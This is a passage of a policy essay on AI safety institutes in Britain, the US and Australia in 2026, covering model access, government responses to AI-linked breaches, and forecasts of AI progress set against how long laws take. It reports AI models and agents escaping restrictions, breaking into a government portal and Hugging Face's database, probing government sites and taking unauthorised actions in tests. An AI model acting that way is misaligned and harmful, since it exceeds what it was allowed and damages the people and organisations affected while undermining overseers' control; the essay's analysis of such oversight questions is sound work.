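The request meant the companies had to choose between withholding their models from one of the world's best-resourced government testers and displeasing the White House, according to Politico's account as retold in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic* on the Greek news site Enikos. Anthropic appeared to have complied. Its launch announcement for Mythos 5.1 said the company was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access.

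A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In public, the British government played the matter down, saying AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged the missing Anthropic model in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, writing that AISI had strong relationships with all the leading developers and still tested some of the most capable models before release.

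In June, the same office and the White House's science office had already asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. The same month, the government imposed temporary export restrictions on two Anthropic models.

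On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed its request that developers not share models with AISI, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

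Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched 40 days before the Telegraph reported the reversal. Access after release cannot replace a missed pre-release test, so even a short interruption can do harm if it falls just before a launch, when a developer can still fix a fault before anyone outside uses the model.

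The episode is the clearest example of the weakness of access by consent, since one government's informal request was enough to suspend another's testing. But a British law might not have prevented this. The easiest duty for Parliament to impose would cover models offered in Britain, and Anthropic had made Mythos 5.1 available only to organisations in the United States. A broader law might apply to any company that does business in Britain, but companies would face conflicting demands from two governments, one of which can restrict their exports. Proposals for statutory access have to deal with this problem of jurisdiction. In this case diplomacy restored access far sooner than Parliament could have passed a bill.

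### CAISSI's record

American developers were also willing to let their own government test their models, which gave CAISI broad access to the industry, at least on paper. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to models before and after release. In May 2026 the centre added Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. It had also updated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

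The centre's troubles came from within the government. In April the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his appointment. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. White House officials also told the centre to take down its announcement of new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, then told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration implemented a new executive order.

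The centre kept testing models and advising other agencies, so parts of the executive branch could still learn from its work. But the advisory-first argument also needs the evidence to reach legislators, because they can't respond to findings they can't see. In August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

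By November the centre still had no permanent director. The replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute was acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This fits an earlier report by The Information, summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They were to report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science office.

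There is a case for moving them. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and the Associated Press reported that some people thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That matters because an adviser whom nobody consults has little influence. Critics feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. The reports don't show that anyone had altered a result, but the centre had already stopped publishing, so outsiders would have found it hard to tell.

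CAISI also had a funding problem. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, although the United States has far more of the companies that need testing. The industry was not the obstacle here, as OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company may want a competent civilian tester for its own reasons, including the hope of avoiding a stricter one, but its support still counts against the idea that developers always try to keep public testers weak.

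### Which failures come from missing powers

We can separate the causes by asking whether the same thing would still have gone wrong if each of these bodies had been able to compel information.

| Failure | Main cause | Would an information power have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Few reports on nanomaterials in Britain and the US | No duty to report | Yes, judging by the French register |
| Poor data in the French register | Weak answers and too little checking | No, France already had one |
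| AISI's missing access in 2024 | Reliance on consent | Probably |
| AISI's interruption in 2026 | Pressure from a foreign government | Only if the law reached models not offered in Britain |
| CAISSI's small budget | Money | No |
| CAISSI's lost directors | Political control | No |
| CAISSI's halt in publishing | Lack of independence | No, but a duty to publish might have |

Critics of advisory-first institutions are therefore right about some of these failures, but CAISSI's experience supports their case less than it seems to. An agency that can compel disclosure still needs people to study what it receives and permission to publish the results. The Bureau of Corporations, for example, could compel evidence but needed the President's permission to publish it.

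Defenders of consent can also argue that legal powers might make developers less helpful. De Zoete's letter credited trusted relationships for AISI's ability to test models from across the industry. A company's engineers can explain how a model works and help testers get its best performance, but a company under compulsion may only hand over the model. The poor entries in the French register suggest this worry is reasonable. Compelled evidence can also create legal problems, as when a court gave the meat-packers immunity in 1906.

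But these costs depend on how officials use a power. A developer that already shares its models would notice little change if the law also required it to, and testers could keep working by agreement and use the power only when a developer refuses. The power would matter most when a company knows something alarming about a model and wants to keep it secret, which is also when testing by consent works worst. AISI's record can't show how often that has happened, because an institute that tests by consent may never learn what a developer has withheld.

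## What governments did when harms appeared in 2026

The last premise of the advisory-first argument is that legislators can add powers in time, once evidence shows they are needed. Nobody could test this premise against events in AI until 2026, when AI systems played a part in several security breaches too serious for ministers to ignore. By then, Britain, the United States and Australia all had government institutes studying AI. By early December, all three governments had made many announcements, but none had enacted a new coercive power over frontier developers.

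### Three breaches

The first breach happened in June, when an OpenAI model in training got past its restrictions and into part of an Australian government portal that held private files. The portal provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), OpenAI did not tell the government until September, and then wrote to a general inbox that staff check once a day. The model had also been able to write data to an internal server, but investigators had found no sign that it took personal information, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*.

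In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to its production database (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

Both breaches began during OpenAI's own training and testing rather than through customer misuse, which complicates the argument for both sides. The evidence of harm came from work inside one company, whereas critics of advisory-first institutions expect it to come with widespread use. But a public tester who sees a model shortly before its release would have been too late to prevent a breach that happened in training.

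Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) took services offline after an attack in late November. Andy Burnham, Prime Minister since July, said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by WSOC-TV, that the authorities had not worked out who was behind it. The attackers may have used a leading company's model or one that anybody can download, so nobody can yet say whether a duty on frontier developers would have made a difference.

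Burnham also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that he gave no breakdown. Some of the increase may have come from organisations looking harder for signs of AI after a summer of stories about such attacks, so the figure is a poor guide to how fast the attacks were growing.

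### Britain's missing bill

Britain had planned binding AI rules well before the harms of 2026. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), the government was drafting an AI bill in September 2024. Press reports indicated that the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and move AISI to arm's length from ministers. The institute, a think tank, supported making some commitments binding but advised ministers not to rush. It thought AISI should never become a regulator, because it would lose its standing as a trusted technical body. It also warned ministers not to repeat what happened with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, whose promised legislation never arrived.

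Two years later there was still no bill, and the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 did not list one for frontier AI. In a letter of 4 September published by UK Parliament, the chair of the Commons science committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face breach, and what companies had to report about such incidents. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation the same month. In the Commons, Burnham faced questions about a warning from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI would pose a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10 percent. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

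On 8 October, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the UK government as struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

Four days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave the speech in which he announced that AISI had resumed testing American models. In Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, he compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. Earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little, he said, because the state could not enforce them. He concluded that government needs institutions with deep expertise as well as laws, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

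The comparison fits AISI's expertise but not its authority. The inspectors of 1833 could enter mills and enforced an Act that limited children's working hours, whereas AISI has no Act to enforce. Narayan asked AI companies not to release any system whose risks they couldn't adequately control, but he couldn't compel them. His request had the same standing as the notices outside villages that Lord Willoughby complained about in 1908.

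Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told ITPro that the government would "consider" stronger protections, "explore" changes to its cyber bill and "look at" the reporting of near misses. In her view, his pledges gave regulators no new power, set no date for action and placed no duty on developers. She added that even a duty to report incidents, the most modest idea, might fall only on the operators of essential services that AI systems attack. Those operators can't report attacks they haven't noticed. In the Medicare breach, the Australian government apparently didn't know that anyone had broken in until OpenAI wrote to it.

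On 20 November the British government stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators in its reply to the human rights committee, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This was close to the position in the 2023 white paper.

### AISI's letter and the four safeguards

Nine days after that response, AISI's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, who asked them to publish the letter the next day. They warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI could come to build more capable AI with no human involvement, which they called recursive self-improvement. They believed, again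 with high uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also judged that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, drawing on Politico, reports that the directors wrote in their letter that signs of recursive self-improvement may become available only once the process has begun. If they are right, even an excellent advisory body might be unable to supply the evidence early enough for anyone to legislate on it. The evidence would come late even without the wide use that Collingridge had in mind, because companies would be improving the technology quickly and in private.

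Burnham read from the letter when he appeared on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. Liam Byrne, who in 2018 had criticised the missing legal basis of the data ethics centre, asked about the risk of losing control. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published a transcript. Burnham called the day "the start of a new conversation" and set out four safeguards:

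1. People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts, possibly placed inside the companies, can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

If Parliament wrote them into law, the second and third would be information powers. The first would also require giving someone the authority to step in when a developer refused. Burnham did not say who would hold that authority.

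He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on these principles in a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. AISI will publish proposals for international standards before then, and Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Business Quarter reports that, when asked about a British AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, and that the government had no timetable for a bill. He accepted that governments might have to start putting safeguards in place before the summit. If a bill waits for the summit, it will arrive more than three years after ministers were reported to be drafting one.

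There is a reasonable case for seeking agreement abroad first. Many leading developers are American, and the events of September had just shown how easily a foreign government could interrupt AISI's access to their models. Companies also distribute capable models openly, which Narayan said makes it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island". But some of the four safeguards don't need other countries' agreement. Parliament could require any company that sells AI in Britain to report serious incidents to a British authority, and the company could comply without breaking another country's law.

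The nearest thing to new law was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would require providers of essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would extend the rules to data centres. The House of Lords was considering it in October, and at the end of November ministers were still promising to pass it. Its duties apply to the organisations that need defending, not to AI developers, and Burnham acknowledged that it doesn't fully deal with AI. It also didn't cover government services such as the DWP. After the attack, the government said it would table an amendment committing the government to review whether to include them.

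Funding came faster than legislation. The Budget had put another £500 million into AI-powered cyber defences, frontier AI testing, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. A Treasury can approve such spending in a single Budget, and its recipients have no reason to object.

### Australia's proposed regulator

Australia went further than Britain after a breach there. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach's direct implications minor, but he was angrier about the months of silence that followed. On 10 November he announced that his government would legislate for mandatory safety and security protections and set up a regulator that could impose "significant penalties". Companies could face these for breaking the safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents rapidly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown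 after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

Under the proposal, Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the technical assessments and the new regulator would enforce the rules. The Tony Blair Institute had worried that a testing body might lose companies' trust if it acquired powers. Creating a separate regulator avoids that danger, although companies would still know that the testers worked with an enforcer.

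An official review of the breach had made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. One was to consider reforming the criminal law. A possible reform was a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models cause harm that they didn't take reasonable steps to stop. A parliamentary committee later made another 46 recommendations, which Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. The committee wants evaluators inside AI companies to have the same sort of access as employees. It also wants to stop regulators from penalising companies on the basis of what they are required to disclose in certain incident reports, though regulators could still investigate independently. That might encourage fuller answers than the French register of nanomaterials received.

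All of this was still a plan. An earlier note from the law firm Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), pointed out that the announcement came with no draft law, starting date or threshold for deciding which companies it covers. The government expects to introduce a bill in early 2027. Even on this quick schedule, at least half a year will have passed between the breach and the first text that Parliament can debate. The government was unaware of the breach for nearly half of that time, and a duty to report would have prevented most of this delay.

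### The American response

The American government set its policy before the summer's breaches became public. Trump had planned to sign an executive order on 21 May, but delayed it because he disliked "certain aspects". The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a narrower version on 2 June.

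Trump's executive order gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Under the framework, developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Under section 3(c), quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), that part of the order cannot be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

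Yet that same month the administration asked OpenAI to limit one release and restricted exports of two Anthropic models. A company that depends on the government for export permission and contracts has good reason to treat a request as an order. So the United States had some ability to hold back a model without a new AI law. But it had no published test for when officials would do so, and companies had no obvious way to appeal. A government may get control quickly by such means, but it can also use them for reasons unrelated to safety.

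After the breaches, the White House again relied on voluntary measures. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce the accord. On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force". A president can give such a body influence by appointing someone close to him, but a general power to license or fine AI developers would have to come from Congress.

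*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she had introduced with Republican Jay Obernolte. The new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to improve AI. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

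Even with a majority, Democrats would need at least four Republican votes to pass most bills in the Senate, because it takes 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the blocking of a vote by refusing to end debate. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Democrats were also divided over who should handle AI, as some incoming committee chairs lobbied against a special panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.

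The table separates what these governments announced from what they put into law.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | What it would do | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 2 June | Invite early access to models | In force, voluntary for developers |
| White House accord | 29 September | Commit six companies to controls and outside auditors | Signed, not enforceable |
| Narayan's pledges | 12 October | Consider incident reporting and stronger protections | No bill |
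| Australian AI regulator | 10 November | Compel reports and evaluations, impose penalties | Bill expected in early 2027 |
| Burnham's four safeguards | 30 November | Set principles for G20 members to agree | Agreement sought in November 2027 |
| UK cyber bill | Before Parliament all autumn | Make essential services report attacks | Not yet law |

### Whether the industry resisted

Critics of advisory-first institutions expect interests that have grown up around a technology to resist control. In 2026, AI was more entrenched in the stock market than in most workplaces. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis wrote in August that the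 share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. About four in five firms were still not using it.

The best evidence of industry resistance in 2026 is the June order, which the law firm Pillsbury describes as reportedly edited to respond to industry concerns. If those reports are right, the industry helped weaken the order before the breaches had given the public much reason to care. The reports don't show which companies objected or what they objected to.

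Chip exports are a better-documented case, and the government already had coercive power over them. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. By May 2026, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had yet been shipped. Having a legal power doesn't protect officials from pressure over how they use it. That pressure can also provoke opposition, and by November members of both parties were trying to write stricter chip controls into the annual defence bill.

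In Britain, the ties between government and the AI industry were more friendly than adversarial. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI, became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* notes that he had been "the driving force" behind the 2023 summit. The chair of the Commons science committee was concerned that Matt Clifford, another former prime minister's AI adviser, had accepted a global lobbying role. These appointments show that the few people who know both government and AI well can move to the industry, which may make ministers slower to see its interests as different from their own. Neither appointment shows that anyone blocked a law.

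But several leading companies were asking for rules. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, Reuters reported. Three days later, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. A second part, published in November, set out principles for legislation, which according to IBTimes UK included risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development. Burnham told MPs that people in the AI companies had told him governments needed to intervene.

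These statements are hard to reconcile with simple resistance, but a general call for rules commits a company to very little. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and the governor then vetoed it. OpenAI's two positions are consistent, since one national law is easier to follow than many state laws. But when it called for national rules in 2026, the president opposed them and Congress was not close to passing any. OpenAI's sincerity will be clearer when there is a particular federal bill to support. Trahan's new version would override only less strict state laws, so companies would not get one of the main benefits they might want from a national law.

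There was a similar gap in transparency. Byrne told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. There may be good security reasons for the redactions, but the company decided on them itself, and an MP had no way to check whether they were justified.

Companies also slowed their own work. In September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after its agents had probed American government websites, according to the Associated Press. On the day Burnham spoke, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. These decisions cost money in a competitive market, so they are better evidence of sincerity than essays. They also show that, in practice, the companies held the fifth step, the power to stop an activity,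 and could decide for themselves when the danger had passed.

Industry resistance in 2026 therefore seems to have been strongest against particular measures, as Chesterman had observed, and weakest against reporting and evaluation, which the leading companies said they wanted. Britain's delay over those two measures is thus harder to blame on the industry, and Breese's account of disagreement among ministers explains it at least as well.

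### Advice or harm

Defenders of advisory-first policy can point to AISI's letter. The Prime Minister quoted it to Parliament the day after it was written, published it and announced a new posture based on it. He called AISI "a global asset" and credited Sunak with creating it. Without the institute, he would have had to rely on companies' own accounts of how fast their models were improving.

The dates suggest a less flattering explanation. AISI had reported in August that AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests. Ministers had known of the Hugging Face breach since the summer. On 20 November, the government was still pointing to existing regulators. AI safety reached the top of the agenda only after an attack on the DWP, within about a week. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough as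 saying that it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised", and that the delay reflects poorly on him.

The two causes can't be separated because they came within days of each other. Burnham said he had taken considerable advice beforehand and heard concerns from several quarters, so he was probably already moving toward action. But the comparison with Australia counts against giving advice most of the credit. Britain had the better-known institute, with years of published tests, yet Australia proposed a regulator first, after a breach of its own website and a company's failure to report it. In the United States, new law is most likely to come from an election.

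Advice seems to have affected what governments proposed more than when they proposed it. Independent evaluation and incident reporting appear in both the British and Australian plans, and AI institutes had spent three years showing that outsiders could evaluate models usefully. This resembles the origins of the Federal Trade Commission, where Rublee had a workable draft ready when a political opportunity came. It is a real contribution, but advisory-first policy is also supposed to produce evidence that leads governments to grant powers before serious harm does.

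A few months is too short a time to show that the promise has failed. The embryo research authority was set up seven years after Warnock recommended it, and legislators in all three countries may act in 2027. Some of the advisers doubted that they had that much time. In May, before any of the three breaches, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, said that the "relative speed" of the technology compared with governments kept her up at night, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

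The governments were also fortunate that the harms they learned from seem to have been limited. The Australian breach apparently exposed no personal data, and the DWP could take its services offline while it dealt with the attack. Parson's condition for waiting for evidence before imposing controls was that the harm in the meantime must be bearable and reversible. The 2026 breaches appear to have met that condition, but the process AISI's directors were warning about might not.

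## Forecasts of AI progress set against the time laws take

The governments that promised AI legislation in 2026 seldom said when it would become enforceable. Earlier laws give some idea of how long that takes. The table below shows the time from each law's first official proposal to its first day of enforcement, which can come long after the legislature votes.

| Law | First official proposal | Enforceable from | Lead time |
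|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | April 2019 | March 2025 | 5 years 11 months |
| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | About 1 year |
| UK Coronavirus Act | 19 March 2020 | 25 March 2020 | 6 days |

The British government proposed a regulator for social media and other online services in an April 2019 white paper. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. The regulator, Ofcom, then had to consult on codes of practice, so it could not enforce the first duties until March 2025, almost a year and a half after the vote.

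The two American states were much faster, partly because they required less. Their laws mainly require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California could also learn from SB 1047, an earlier bill that was vetoed. If we count from that bill's introduction in February 2024, California took 23 months, about as long as New York.

The British government could create AISI quickly because it needed no law, since it wasn't asking Parliament for authority over anyone. It announced a taskforce on AI models in April 2023 and opened the institute that grew out of it in November, just over six months later.

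These examples probably make legislation look faster than it is, because the table includes only bills that passed. Britain's frontier AI bill has no lead time yet because ministers have never introduced it.

### How the EU reworked its AI Act

The European Commission's draft of 21 April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. Software for ranking job applicants counted as high-risk, and its providers would have had to meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. But a general-purpose model can rank job applicants, write software and answer medical questions, and its developer may not know which of these a customer plans to use it for. The draft put almost no duties on developers of such models.

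In December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the EU's member states agreed on a version of the AI Act that covered general-purpose systems but left most of the detail for later. The European Parliament added duties for developers of "foundation models" in June 2023. In December 2023, negotiators agreed that all developers of general-purpose models would have some duties, and that those whose models posed "systemic risk" would have more. The law presumes such a risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act came into force in August 2024, the duties on general-purpose models applied a year later, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

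Advocates of waiting can fairly say that the first draft was out of date within twenty months. Legislators had picked the wrong unit to regulate, as the British Parliament did when it wrote speed limits for steam locomotives. But critics of waiting can point out that the new powers took three years and two months from the European Parliament's amendments of June 2023, well under the five years in the table, because a bill was already in progress. Britain waited for better knowledge and still has no equivalent law.

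The European Commission proposed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems in 2021. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The earliest will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal, and over a year after the powers over general-purpose models, which were added later, become enforceable.

### What the forecasts refer to

A government can use a forecast to judge whether five years is too long only if the forecast clearly defines the event it predicts. The shortest of the prominent forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI with no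 human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers with no AI. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, they also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. This milestone is much harder to reach, because a company could automate its own research while most office work around the world stayed much the same.

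The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is at the other end. It surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, on when most members of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. A commercially available system counts as AGI if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel would agree before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

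These medians cover a wide range. The experts put a 25 percent chance on AGI arriving by 2039, again assuming it arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that it does gives roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039, on a definition that few people would call loose.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus fall in between. In July 2026, their median date for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that the system must pass a range of cognitive and robotics tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to expose it as a machine. The robotics tests could delay the date by years without making AI easier to control. A second question with easier tests, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), had a median of August 2028.

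The dates differ by decades partly because they are for different milestones. Automating AI research requires success in one field, where companies have plenty of data and can check much of the work by computer. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires success in every office job, at a reasonable price, and then agreement among the panel. The forecasts also make different assumptions about politics. Since August, AI Futures has assumed that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, while someone answering the institute's question has to allow for pauses, regulation and wars.

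Forecasters also have real disagreements. People with short timelines think automated research would speed up progress, so the harder milestones would soon follow the first. Others expect AI to do well where a computer can check its work, and much less well where it takes judgement or a slow experiment to tell whether the work succeeded.

The moment that matters for the Collingridge dilemma is the last one at which control is feasible, and none of these dates marks it. Mowshowitz lists a separate milestone, the "Point of No Return", when human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. It could come before AI can do every office job, if a company has already handed its research to AI that its staff can't supervise. It could also come long afterwards, or never, if governments can still switch off data centres.

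### How reliable the measurements are

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and rates the difficulty of each by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes a given share of the time, usually half. Time horizons have doubled about every four months in recent years.

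If the length of the tasks AI models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow 64-fold during a two-year legislative process. If legislators began drafting a bill when the best model could complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, then by the time the bill passed, the best model could complete tasks that take a person 1,024 hours, or about half a working year. The legislators would have written their definitions for systems quite unlike the ones the law then had to cover.

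This figure depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's estimate for the years since 2019 is seven months, which gives an 11-fold increase over two years. Its January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024 is 89 days, which gives nearly a 300-fold increase over the same span. The trend could also slow down or speed up, for instance if companies ran short of computing power or if AI began to do more of the research.

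A model that can complete tasks 64 times as long isn't necessarily 64 times as dangerous. These task lengths are usually measured at a 50 percent success rate. METR put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more at that rate, but at only 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80 percent success rate. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using then.

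METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, whose title states the main finding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the harder tests. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests cover only a small sample of a researcher's work, but choosing a good question is a large part of that work, and the part that a superhuman AI researcher would have to take over.

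The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares the charts with data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI, and finds that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. He writes that the length of task models could complete at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would imply. Four months is a short period, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, whose progress had most alarmed the AI Futures forecasters.

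A METR study of Anthropic, published in early November, had persuaded them to shorten their forecasts. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Outsiders can't fully check the study. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress, which readers would most need to judge whether the acceleration will last.

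The arithmetic behind such forecasts is simple enough to try. In August the AI Futures Project described a model of when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model starts from the speed-up that AI gives to programmers and assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(required speed-up − 1) / (present speed-up − 1)]

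Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's authors, estimated a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Starting in August 2026, that gives May 2028. But an earlier METR study had measured speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low. If the present speed-up were 1.2, the growth would take 33 months and the forecast would be May 2029. A disagreement about how much faster programmers work today therefore moves the forecast by a year, which is as long as the period of study in the comparison that follows.

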